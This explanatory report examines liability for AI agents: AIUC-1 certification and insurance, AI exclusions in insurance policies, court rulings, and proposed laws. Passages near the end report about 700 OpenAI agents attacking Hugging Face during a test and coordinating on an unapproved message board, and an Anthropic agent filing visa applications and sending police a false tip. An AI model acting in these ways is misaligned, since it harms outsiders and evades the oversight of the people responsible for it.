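AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that comes with a route to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, launched it in July 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire and that another founder had been chief operating officer of the evaluator METR. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and the nonprofit research organization MITRE helped develop the standard.

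Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide published by the certified company ElevenLabs, that the standard has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. The standard has 130 controls under these requirements. Half are mandatory, and whether the others apply depends on what the agent does.

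Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fill the gaps. It then attacks the live system with thousands of test cases modeled on real incidents, and an outside auditor examines the evidence. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes this process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The auditing firm Sensiba and the British standards body BSI now also conduct these audits. Limebear says the auditor makes the final decision, but Schellman says AIUC issues the certificate.

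A certificate lasts twelve months, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may revise the standard as often. A vendor could still replace its model the day after a test and run the new one for almost three months before AIUC tests it. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risk, AIUC itself recommends that banks reassess an agent when its model changes.

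The same document shows what the standard would require of an agent that handles money. The vendor must restrict which tools the agent can use, limit its transactions and record its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent do something unauthorized. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so an agent could apparently earn a certificate without it. Unless the tester thought to send the agent an invoice with new bank details, these controls might not stop the forged invoice, because paying invoices was the agent's job.

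AIUC told Reinsurance News that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on the audit results, with better terms for safer systems. This gives a vendor a reason to fix faults it might otherwise tolerate, if the discount exceeds the cost of the repair.

### What ElevenLabs has disclosed

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced the first policy linked to AIUC-1 in February 2026. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says customers can now insure against risks such as an agent giving someone wrong information. The announcement omits the policy's limit, price and exclusions, as well as the number of tests the agents failed.

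The tests average only about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed every one, and the tests were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate in a category would be about 0.7 percent. That rate could still mean many failures for a company whose platform runs more than three million agents. The tests were deliberately hostile, though, so the failure rate in ordinary calls is probably much lower.

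CSIS puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million per policyholder. AIUC does not appear to have published its prices, the number of agents that failed certification or any claim it has paid. Few agents may fail at the last stage, since AIUC helps vendors fix gaps first. The lack of known claims could mean that certified agents are safe, but it could also mean that the policies are new or narrow.

Certification can be quick for companies that build on a certified platform. ElevenLabs says its customers start with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, got its voice agent certified in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. This is a sensible way to spread safeguards, because one platform can build them for thousands of customers. But much of a customer's certificate then describes the platform, while the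 mistakes that cost money may come from what the customer connected to it.

Lovable, a company whose AI agents write software, got its certificate in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the certificate comes with cover for customers through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share unusual risks. Customers should still ask to see a policy that names them, because a certificate on a website doesn't oblige any insurer to pay.

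### AIUC profits from its own standard

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Each new certificate is a possible insurance sale, so AIUC gains when vendors pass. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and rated much of that debt too highly.

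AIUC's founders reply that insurance corrects the incentive, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that insurers in general risk their own money on their judgment, while an auditor chosen by a developer wants to be hired again.

AIUC's incentive to certify strictly depends on who pays the claims. If insurers at Lloyd's pay them and AIUC earns a flat commission on each sale, AIUC loses little from a bad certificate, at least until those insurers stop working with it. A commission that shrinks as claims rise would give it a much stronger reason to be strict. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its commission terms and its failure rate.

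Kvist compares AIUC to the independent organizations that crash-test cars. Car insurers fund the best-known American one, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which does not sell policies to the carmakers it rates. AIUC also has a large interest in growth. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about two decades to reach several billion dollars a year in US premiums.

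Even a strict tester can examine only what the vendor submits. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. He recommends asking the vendor for those details, including the model version, and for the latest quarterly results. He considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested the agent, which is more than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 provides.

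### Policies for poor accuracy and for accidents

Other insurers sell cover without requiring AIUC's certificate. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Policy | What triggers payment | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Measured performance falls below an agreed level | The agent matches 96% of invoices correctly when the vendor had promised 99% |
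| Armilla's AI liability policy | Losses or claims from underperformance, hallucinations, other errors or broken regulations | A supplier sues over a false statement the agent sent to its bank |
| Cowbell's AI liability policy | An "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without approval or under a fraudster's influence | The agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster and the bank can't recover it |

Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold aiSure policies since 2018. They suit promises about average performance, because the insurer can test the system beforehand and both sides agree on the measurement. A policy is likely to set a lower threshold than the vendor's own promise. If an agent processes 500 invoices a month with a true error rate of 1 percent, it will often miss a 99 percent accuracy target through bad luck, but its accuracy would fall below 97 percent less than once in 10,000 months.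 A policy that pays only below 97 percent would cover a real decline in quality and leave the vendor to bear ordinary fluctuations.

Armilla, a Canadian company, offers broader cover. It serves both AI vendors and their customers, according to Lloyd's (*Armilla AI*). In January 2026 it raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organization (Armilla AI, 2026). Broad wording helps when nobody can predict how an agent will fail, but it also makes it easier to dispute whether "underperformance" happened.

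Cowbell's policy fits the forged invoice best. The company announced it in November 2026 and will sell it from January 1, 2027, to US businesses that use agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists unrecovered funds among the losses the policy may cover. It may also pay for investigating an incident, correcting wrong output, and the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. The announcement doesn't give limits, prices or exclusions.

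With a policy like this, the furniture maker could recover its money without proving that the vendor broke a promise. The contract would still matter, because an insurer that pays a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but only for what the customer could have claimed. Cowbell might recover the $400,000 from the vendor under the strong clause, but almost nothing under standard terms. An insurer that reads its customers' contracts could therefore charge less to those that negotiated strong clauses.

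### Exclusions in general liability policies

While these specialists sell cover for AI, the large insurers have been removing it from ordinary business policies. Most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation in advertising. In July the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

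Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W.R. Berkley's excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was involved.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. These figures cover permission to exclude AI, which insurers may not use. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. There seems to be no public count of how many businesses now hold a policy with an AI exclusion.

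Another widely quoted figure exaggerates the problem. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for an insurance industry think tank, checks 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, employment insurance still pays for a biased hiring tool, which nobody expects product liability insurance to cover.

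The exclusions matter more to the furniture maker for its timber-drying kiln than for the forged invoice. General liability insurance would not normally have covered the stolen money, which takes a separate crime policy that CSIS says most businesses lack. But a general liability policy might well have paid if a kiln fire spread to the workshop next door. If an agent controlled the kiln and the policy excluded generative AI, the furniture maker itself would have to pay the neighbor. Under Microsoft's terms for high-risk uses, it might have to cover Microsoft's costs too.

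Insurers understandably exclude risks they can't price. They have few past claims to work from, and they often don't know which customers use AI or for what. But under a blanket exclusion, a careful business loses cover along with everyone else.

### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

Kvist argues that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". People made much the same argument for cyber insurance, but researchers have mostly found its effects disappointing. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, who study the economics of security, reviewed the evidence in 2020 and judged cyber insurance a weak form of governance. Insurers rarely wrote basic security measures into their policies, and their discounts for better security were too small to change many decisions. They did more to help companies after a breach, by paying for lawyers and investigators.

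Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff came to a similar conclusion in 2025, as CSIS recounts. Insurers competed on price and coverage, so an insurer that asked hard questions risked losing the customer to one that didn't. Insurers also paid customers' ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks.

Insurers became stricter once they lost money. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many refused to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. Few customers enforce their vendors' questionnaire answers that firmly. The insurers' response to ransomware suggests that they can improve security when a safeguard is cheap, easy to verify and clearly linked to expensive claims,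 although they took about twenty years to reach that point.

CSIS accepts that cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it, but says this was because they lacked tools for inspecting customers, shared records of incidents, and standards that an auditor could check. It wants governments to help create all three for AI. The argument is plausible, but elsewhere in the same report CSIS credits cyber insurers with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with accepting that they didn't reduce risk.

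AIUC's quarterly tests are an improvement on a form that a customer fills in once a year, but competition could weaken them. If a rival offered the same cover after a short questionnaire, many vendors would choose it, and AIUC would have to lower its demands or lose business until the rival started receiving claims.

### When one model fails many customers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a given year. The insurer expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, $20 million will cover them in more than 499 years out of 500.

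Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that hits all of them at once, again with a 1 percent chance per year. The expected loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one, and it must keep the $1 billion available. If investors want 5 percent a year for risking that money, that adds $50 million to the annual cost, compared with $1 million in the independent case. Each business would pay about $60,000 for its policy instead of about $11,000, before the insurer's expenses.

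Real portfolios fall in between, since customers use several models and configure them differently. Still, the example helps explain why limits are low. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers normally pass part of a large risk to other insurers, but this helps less if those insurers' customers use the same models.

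Model companies have trouble buying enough insurance themselves. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in one copyright case and paid it from its own funds.

The invoice agent's vendor has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 500 customers hold the strong clause, the vendor has promised up to $250 million in total. A policy at Armilla's maximum would pay a tenth of that if one faulty model misdirected every customer's payments. The furniture maker should therefore ask how many other customers share the vendor's policy limit.

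An insurer can reduce the danger by finding out what its customers have in common. AIUC suggests that banks and regulators track how many institutions rely on the same model, how much money an agent can move and how quickly, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. Insurers could track the same things. For example, a business that holds each payment for a day is much cheaper to insure against a shared fault.

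For the largest losses, CSIS proposes that the US government back private insurers, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This would probably make cover easier to get. The scheme would be harder to design than the nuclear one, because regulators know where every reactor is, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. It could also weaken the pressure insurers put on vendors. An insurer that knows taxpayers will bear the worst losses has less reason to care whether a vendor releases its models in stages.

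## How do courts and statutes treat the promises, and who is left unprotected?

A liability insurer generally pays only what its policyholder legally owes, which can differ from the liability set out in the contract. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a disclaimer or a liability cap, although between businesses they usually enforce both. People who never signed the contract can also sue, and its limits generally don't bind them.

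### When US courts reject a limit

Every US state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods, and New York's warranty rules are its version of that law. Under Article 2, a business customer can argue that a limit on liability is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court should not enforce it. Companies seldom win this argument, because judges expect them to read contracts and hire lawyers. Article 2 presumes that it is unconscionable for a seller to exclude consequential loss when a consumer product injures someone, but it makes no such presumption for commercial losses.

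The customer can also argue that the only remedy in the contract has failed "of its essential purpose". The usual example is a seller that promises only repairs and then can't make the product work. According to the official comments, a contract must leave "at least a fair quantum of remedy" for a breach. The weak version of the furniture maker's clause allowed only service credits, and a credit of a few hundred dollars against a $400,000 loss might well fall short. A cap of twelve months' fees is harder to attack because it leaves the customer something. Even when a remedy fails, many courts enforce a separate clause that excludes consequential loss.

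Article 2 may not cover the invoice agent. Courts have often treated software as goods when the customer received a copy. A customer of an online service receives no copy, so courts are more likely to call it a service and apply general contract law. The implied warranty of fitness then usually doesn't arise, though a judge may still borrow Article 2's rule on failed remedies. Many states have adopted 2022 amendments on mixed sales. Under these, Article 2 would probably cover a timber-drying kiln that comes with an AI controller, because the deal is mainly for the kiln, but a subscription to an invoice agent includes no goods.

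In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, proposed that vendors who charge for software must warrant that it has no material hidden defects they knew about. No disclaimer could remove that warranty. The rule would suit AI well, since vendors test their models and often know of faults before customers do. But it is only a recommendation, and courts have made little use of it.

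### Willful harm in California

Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract can't excuse anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury to others. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars clauses that only limit the damages. New England Country Foods, which sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's, alleged that its manufacturer, VanLaw, had copied the recipe and tried to take over the business. Their contract excluded lost profits, but the court held that the exclusion could not protect VanLaw from a claim for willful injury.

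The court still lets companies cap what they owe for breaking a contract, even on purpose, unless they also violate a separate legal duty. If the invoice agent's vendor deliberately skips the promised 30 days' notice of a new model, the cap probably applies. It probably doesn't apply if the vendor knows that the new model pays forged invoices and lies about this to win a renewal, because lying to a customer is fraud whatever the contract says.

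The law does not recognize intent in an AI agent, so the customer has to prove what people at the vendor knew. The best evidence would be test results and internal messages, which the vendor holds.

### The reasonableness test in the United Kingdom

British courts have more freedom to reject a cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a vendor that uses its own standard terms must show that a limit on its liability was reasonable when the parties signed. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers the vendor's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. No contract can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

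The leading software case resembles that of the invoice agent. International Computers Limited supplied the city council of St Albans with software to administer a local tax. A software error overstated the population by 2,966, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped liability at £100,000, although the company was insured for £50 million. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed, but it reduced the damages because the council had recovered part of the money from taxpayers the year after the shortfall.

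In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), by contrast, the same court upheld a cap equal to the contract price, about £105,000, against a claim of £5.5 million. Watford was an experienced company that had negotiated some of the terms, and it used similar limits with its own customers.

The spread of AI exclusions in insurance policies could therefore weaken customers' cases, because a vendor that can't buy cover for its agent's mistakes has a better argument that a low cap was reasonable. Negotiation can hurt the customer too, because the test for contractual liability applies only if the customer signed the vendor's standard terms. If the customer wins several changes, a court may no longer regard the contract as standard, although the test would still apply to a claim for negligence. The Act also gives little help to a foreign customer whose only link to Britain is a clause choosing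 English law.

### Why there are few rulings on AI warranties

No court appears to have published a decision on whether an AI system's behavior broke a warranty between two businesses. The nearest cases involve automated trading. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led customers' accounts to trade with B2C2's software at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its promise that completed trades were final. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. This made sense because the program followed fixed rules, but it would work less well for a language model, because nobody writes the specific rule that leads the model to accept an invoice as genuine.

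A Hong Kong investor lost more than $20 million through a fund that an AI system traded. The manager, Tyndaris, sued in London for unpaid fees, and the investor countersued, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated the system's abilities. They reportedly settled before trial, so the court never decided what a sales pitch about AI commits a vendor to.

Many vendors' terms require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court. An arbitrator can hear experts, order a vendor to produce its logs and award damages, often faster than a judge. But the parties usually keep the decision confidential, and it binds nobody else. If ten customers arbitrate over the same faulty agent, the tenth may have to prove the fault from scratch, while the vendor has learned which arguments work. Lawyers drafting new contracts can't learn from the confidential decisions. Delta's suit against CrowdStrike is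 valuable partly because it is in open court.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) makes the related complaint that courts are slow and most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers draft without any expert investigation of what went wrong. The criticism is fair, although Dattani and co-author Kvist founded AIUC, which sells insurance as an alternative to lawsuits.

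### When an outsider sues

Jake Moffatt, the traveler who sued Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, won about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada said it would comply. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because Moffatt couldn't have known that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another.

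The decision did not require the chatbot's supplier to pay. An airline in that position can try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, but "as is" terms would probably defeat the claim. The law firm Holland & Hart warns in its note *When AI Decisions Allegedly Cause Harm, Who Bears the Risk?* that "outsourcing the technology does not outsource the liability".

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a vendor may also be liable to outsiders. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him more than 100 times. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Discrimination law can cover an employer's "agent", here a company that acts for the employer, and in 2024 the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be one. The law firm Akin explains that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's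 software made. Employers had arguably handed the software their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over who might join the case, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). On June 22, 2026, the court also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. On July 6 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

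None of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, complains that commentators read too much into a March 2026 order. As in Delta's case, the judge only assumed that the allegations were true.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor will have less to gain from a contract that makes customers responsible for every decision, because rejected applicants never agreed to that contract and could sue the vendor directly. The vendor could still demand repayment from the employer if the contract gives it an indemnity, so a small employer might end up paying for a fault in software it couldn't inspect.

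The timber supplier is better protected than Mobley was. If the furniture maker pays a fraudster, it normally still owes the supplier for the timber, unless the supplier's own carelessness enabled the fraud. The supplier doesn't need to prove anything about AI, and its only loss is the delay if the furniture maker can afford to pay twice.

### Laws that a contract can't override

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the plaintiff was partly at fault. The law would have ruled out an argument like Air Canada's. It is much less help to a customer suing its vendor, because it doesn't create a new kind of claim or prohibit liability caps.

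The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives much stronger protection to the people it covers. It treats software, including AI and online services, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit that liability by contract. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

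The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, people there will generally have to rely on older law, because they can't sue a private company under a directive alone.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses. Suppose a defective AI controller in the furniture maker's kiln starts a fire that spreads to a neighbor's property.

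| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The neighbor's burns | Yes |
| The neighbor's family car | Yes |
| A laptop the neighbor uses both at home and for work | Yes |
| Family photos stored on the laptop | Yes, unless there is a free backup |
| Woodworking machines the neighbor uses only for business | No |
| The furniture maker's own kiln and lost sales | No |

The directive doesn't cover the forged invoice either, because the furniture maker is a company and lost only money. Where the directive does apply, the neighbor can claim the full amount from either the maker of the controller or the maker of a defective component, such as the model. Contracts between those companies can still affect which of them finally pays.

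A second proposed European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for liability legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm that occurs during testing, before a company has sold anything.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. A model supplier that offered only "as is" terms would therefore not meet this requirement. But Article 25 does not cap liability or specify who pays for an error. Most contracts now in use also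 predate the high-risk duties, which under amendments agreed in 2026 start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### American proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would protect outsiders directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bill would not override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises a system in which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

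In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Other proposals would change contracts between businesses. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make terms between a developer and a business customer unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm under the Act or state law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The same section covers terms that waive rights or rule out a forum, so it could also weaken arbitration clauses. Lawyers would argue over what "unreasonably" means, as British lawyers have argued over reasonableness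 under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has written a model product liability bill for US states that would void any business contract shifting a frontier developer's liability onto others. Microsoft's terms currently require customers to cover the company's costs if a high-risk use injures someone. The bill would void that requirement if its definition of a frontier developer included Microsoft. Microsoft might then charge more or refuse to serve risky uses. A furniture maker that couldn't have paid the indemnity anyway might accept this in exchange for no longer owing it.

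### Harm to a company that bought nothing

Hugging Face was not a customer of the service that harmed it when OpenAI's agents broke into it during a hacking test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board OpenAI had not approved. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

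A warranty to OpenAI's customers would not have helped Hugging Face, which had made no agreement about the test. Hugging Face would have to rely on tort law, which lets people sue over harm without a contract. The twelve-month cap in OpenAI's customer agreement would not apply, because the claim wouldn't arise under that agreement. But Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless or had broken some other legal duty, and OpenAI held most of the evidence.

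California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

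Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. A business customer that signed an "as is" contract might be unable to sue over those statements, but the state is not bound by that contract. If California wins on this point, companies will have to be more careful about what they promise in public, even if they promise little in contracts. The orders Bonta seeks might prevent another break-in but would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

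Outsiders may not learn that an AI has affected them. In October Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill out US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*) reports that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the incidents, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs. Little harm resulted. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help repair any damage. A customer can get a similar right by contract, but a police department that isn't a customer has to rely on the government or on the company's goodwill.

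Businesses that lose income without suffering physical damage are the least protected. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles drove residents away in 2015, local businesses sued for lost trade. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, partly because it saw no clear way to limit liability if everyone with a financial loss could sue. Many other US courts follow a similar rule for negligence. If a faulty AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops could lose sales and have no claim against anyone.

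### Losses larger than a vendor can pay

Such an event is plausible. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed how to handle the backlash from an incident that cuts off financial services, internet access, power or water.

Winning a lawsuit does little good if the defendant can't pay. Suppose a vendor has $10 million in assets and insurance, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agent causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year. But the vendor can lose no more than $10 million, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year. If the damage occurred, the victims would share the $10 million, which is one cent for each dollar they lost.

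The same limit weakens the vendor's reason to be careful. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance of the accident would save the public $500,000 a year but save the vendor only $5,000. A vendor concerned only with liability would not buy it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Removing the liability cap from a contract does not solve it, because bankruptcy still limits what the vendor can pay.

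Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took every precaution, as tiger owners must in many places. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Kahn warns that the rule might not work, could discourage open-source models, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The last effect seems plausible, since a company that must pay for its customers' accidents may prefer to run the business itself. Strict liability also wouldn't help victims collect from a company that doesn't have the money to pay.

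States could require AI companies to carry insurance, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, points out that this works only if the companies are liable. Otherwise the insurer never expects to pay claims, so its premiums don't reflect the danger.

American nuclear law combines insurance with a shared fund. Each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. Dattani and colleagues propose a similar scheme for frontier AI, in which the AI companies would jointly own a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce standards, and the companies would review one another's incidents. A company that has to help pay for a rival's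 accident has a good reason to inspect the rival's safeguards. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more. The companies could also agree to be lenient with one another.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a disaster it could never pay for. A jury could base the damages on that larger risk, so the company would pay while it still had the money. A judge might find the Hugging Face break-in a suitable case for this, but courts normally tie punitive damages to malice or reckless conduct and to the harm that actually happened, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

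A regulator that can stop a dangerous model before it causes harm doesn't have to worry about whether the developer could pay for the damage. The SAFE AI Act draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model. That power would take effect almost as soon as the act became law, while most of the act's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

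## Do the contracts give vendors a reason to build safer systems?

Until regulators can stop a dangerous model, most of the pressure on vendors must come from customers, insurers and courts. A contract adds to that pressure only if an accident or a broken promise would cost the vendor more than the safeguard that prevents it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary consumer products.

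### Why sellers offer warranties

One reason to offer a warranty is to insure the buyer. *Warranties* (Wehrt, 1998), a survey of the economic literature, describes a buyer who dislikes risk and a seller who doesn't mind it. If neither can affect how often the product fails, the best contract repays the buyer's whole loss, and the seller adds the expected cost to the price. This reasoning fits AI poorly, because a vendor's losses don't average out if one faulty model harms every customer at once.

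A warranty can also reveal which product is better. Suppose two vendors offer the furniture maker invoice agents that look the same. The careful vendor spends $5,000 more a year on each customer, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of sending $400,000 to a fraudster. The other vendor's agent has a 3 percent chance. Without warranties, the less careful vendor gets the sale by charging less. If both vendors promise to repay the loss, the careful one expects to pay $4,000 a year in claims and its rival $12,000, so the careful vendor can charge $3,000 less despite its extra spending. In 1977, the economist Michael Spence described a market in which better firms offer larger warranties.

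In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argued that even a monopolist can't hide poor quality from rational buyers. He imagined a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers who see a label reading "at least six apples" infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. They should be just as suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* similarly treats AI disclaimers as proof that developers have "zero confidence in the app", and calls for requiring developers to warrant accuracy, safety and other qualities.

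That reading is too harsh, because in Grossman's model the seller knows its product's quality, and nothing else affects the chance of failure. An AI vendor may not know how often its agent will fail for a particular customer, because the customer's settings also affect the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all disclaim most promises about output, so their disclaimers don't help a customer choose among them. A generous guarantee can also mislead customers. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* (a marketing model) shows how a newcomer with a less reliable product may offer a longer warranty than an established rival, because buyers know less about the newcomer.

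Overconfident customers can undo the benefit of warranties. In one of Wehrt's examples, buyers believe that products fail a third as often as they do. A furniture maker that made this mistake would put its expected loss at $4,000 with the cheaper agent and about $1,300 with the careful one. It wouldn't pay $5,000 more to save $2,700, and a $12,000 warranty would look like a bad deal, so it would buy the cheaper agent without a warranty.

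In *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982), the law professor George Priest described a warranty as a way to divide work, with each side responsible for the precautions it can take more cheaply. This explains why many warranties lapse if the owner opens the product. The furniture maker's strong clause divides the work in the same way, since the vendor answers for the account check and the customer must leave it switched on.

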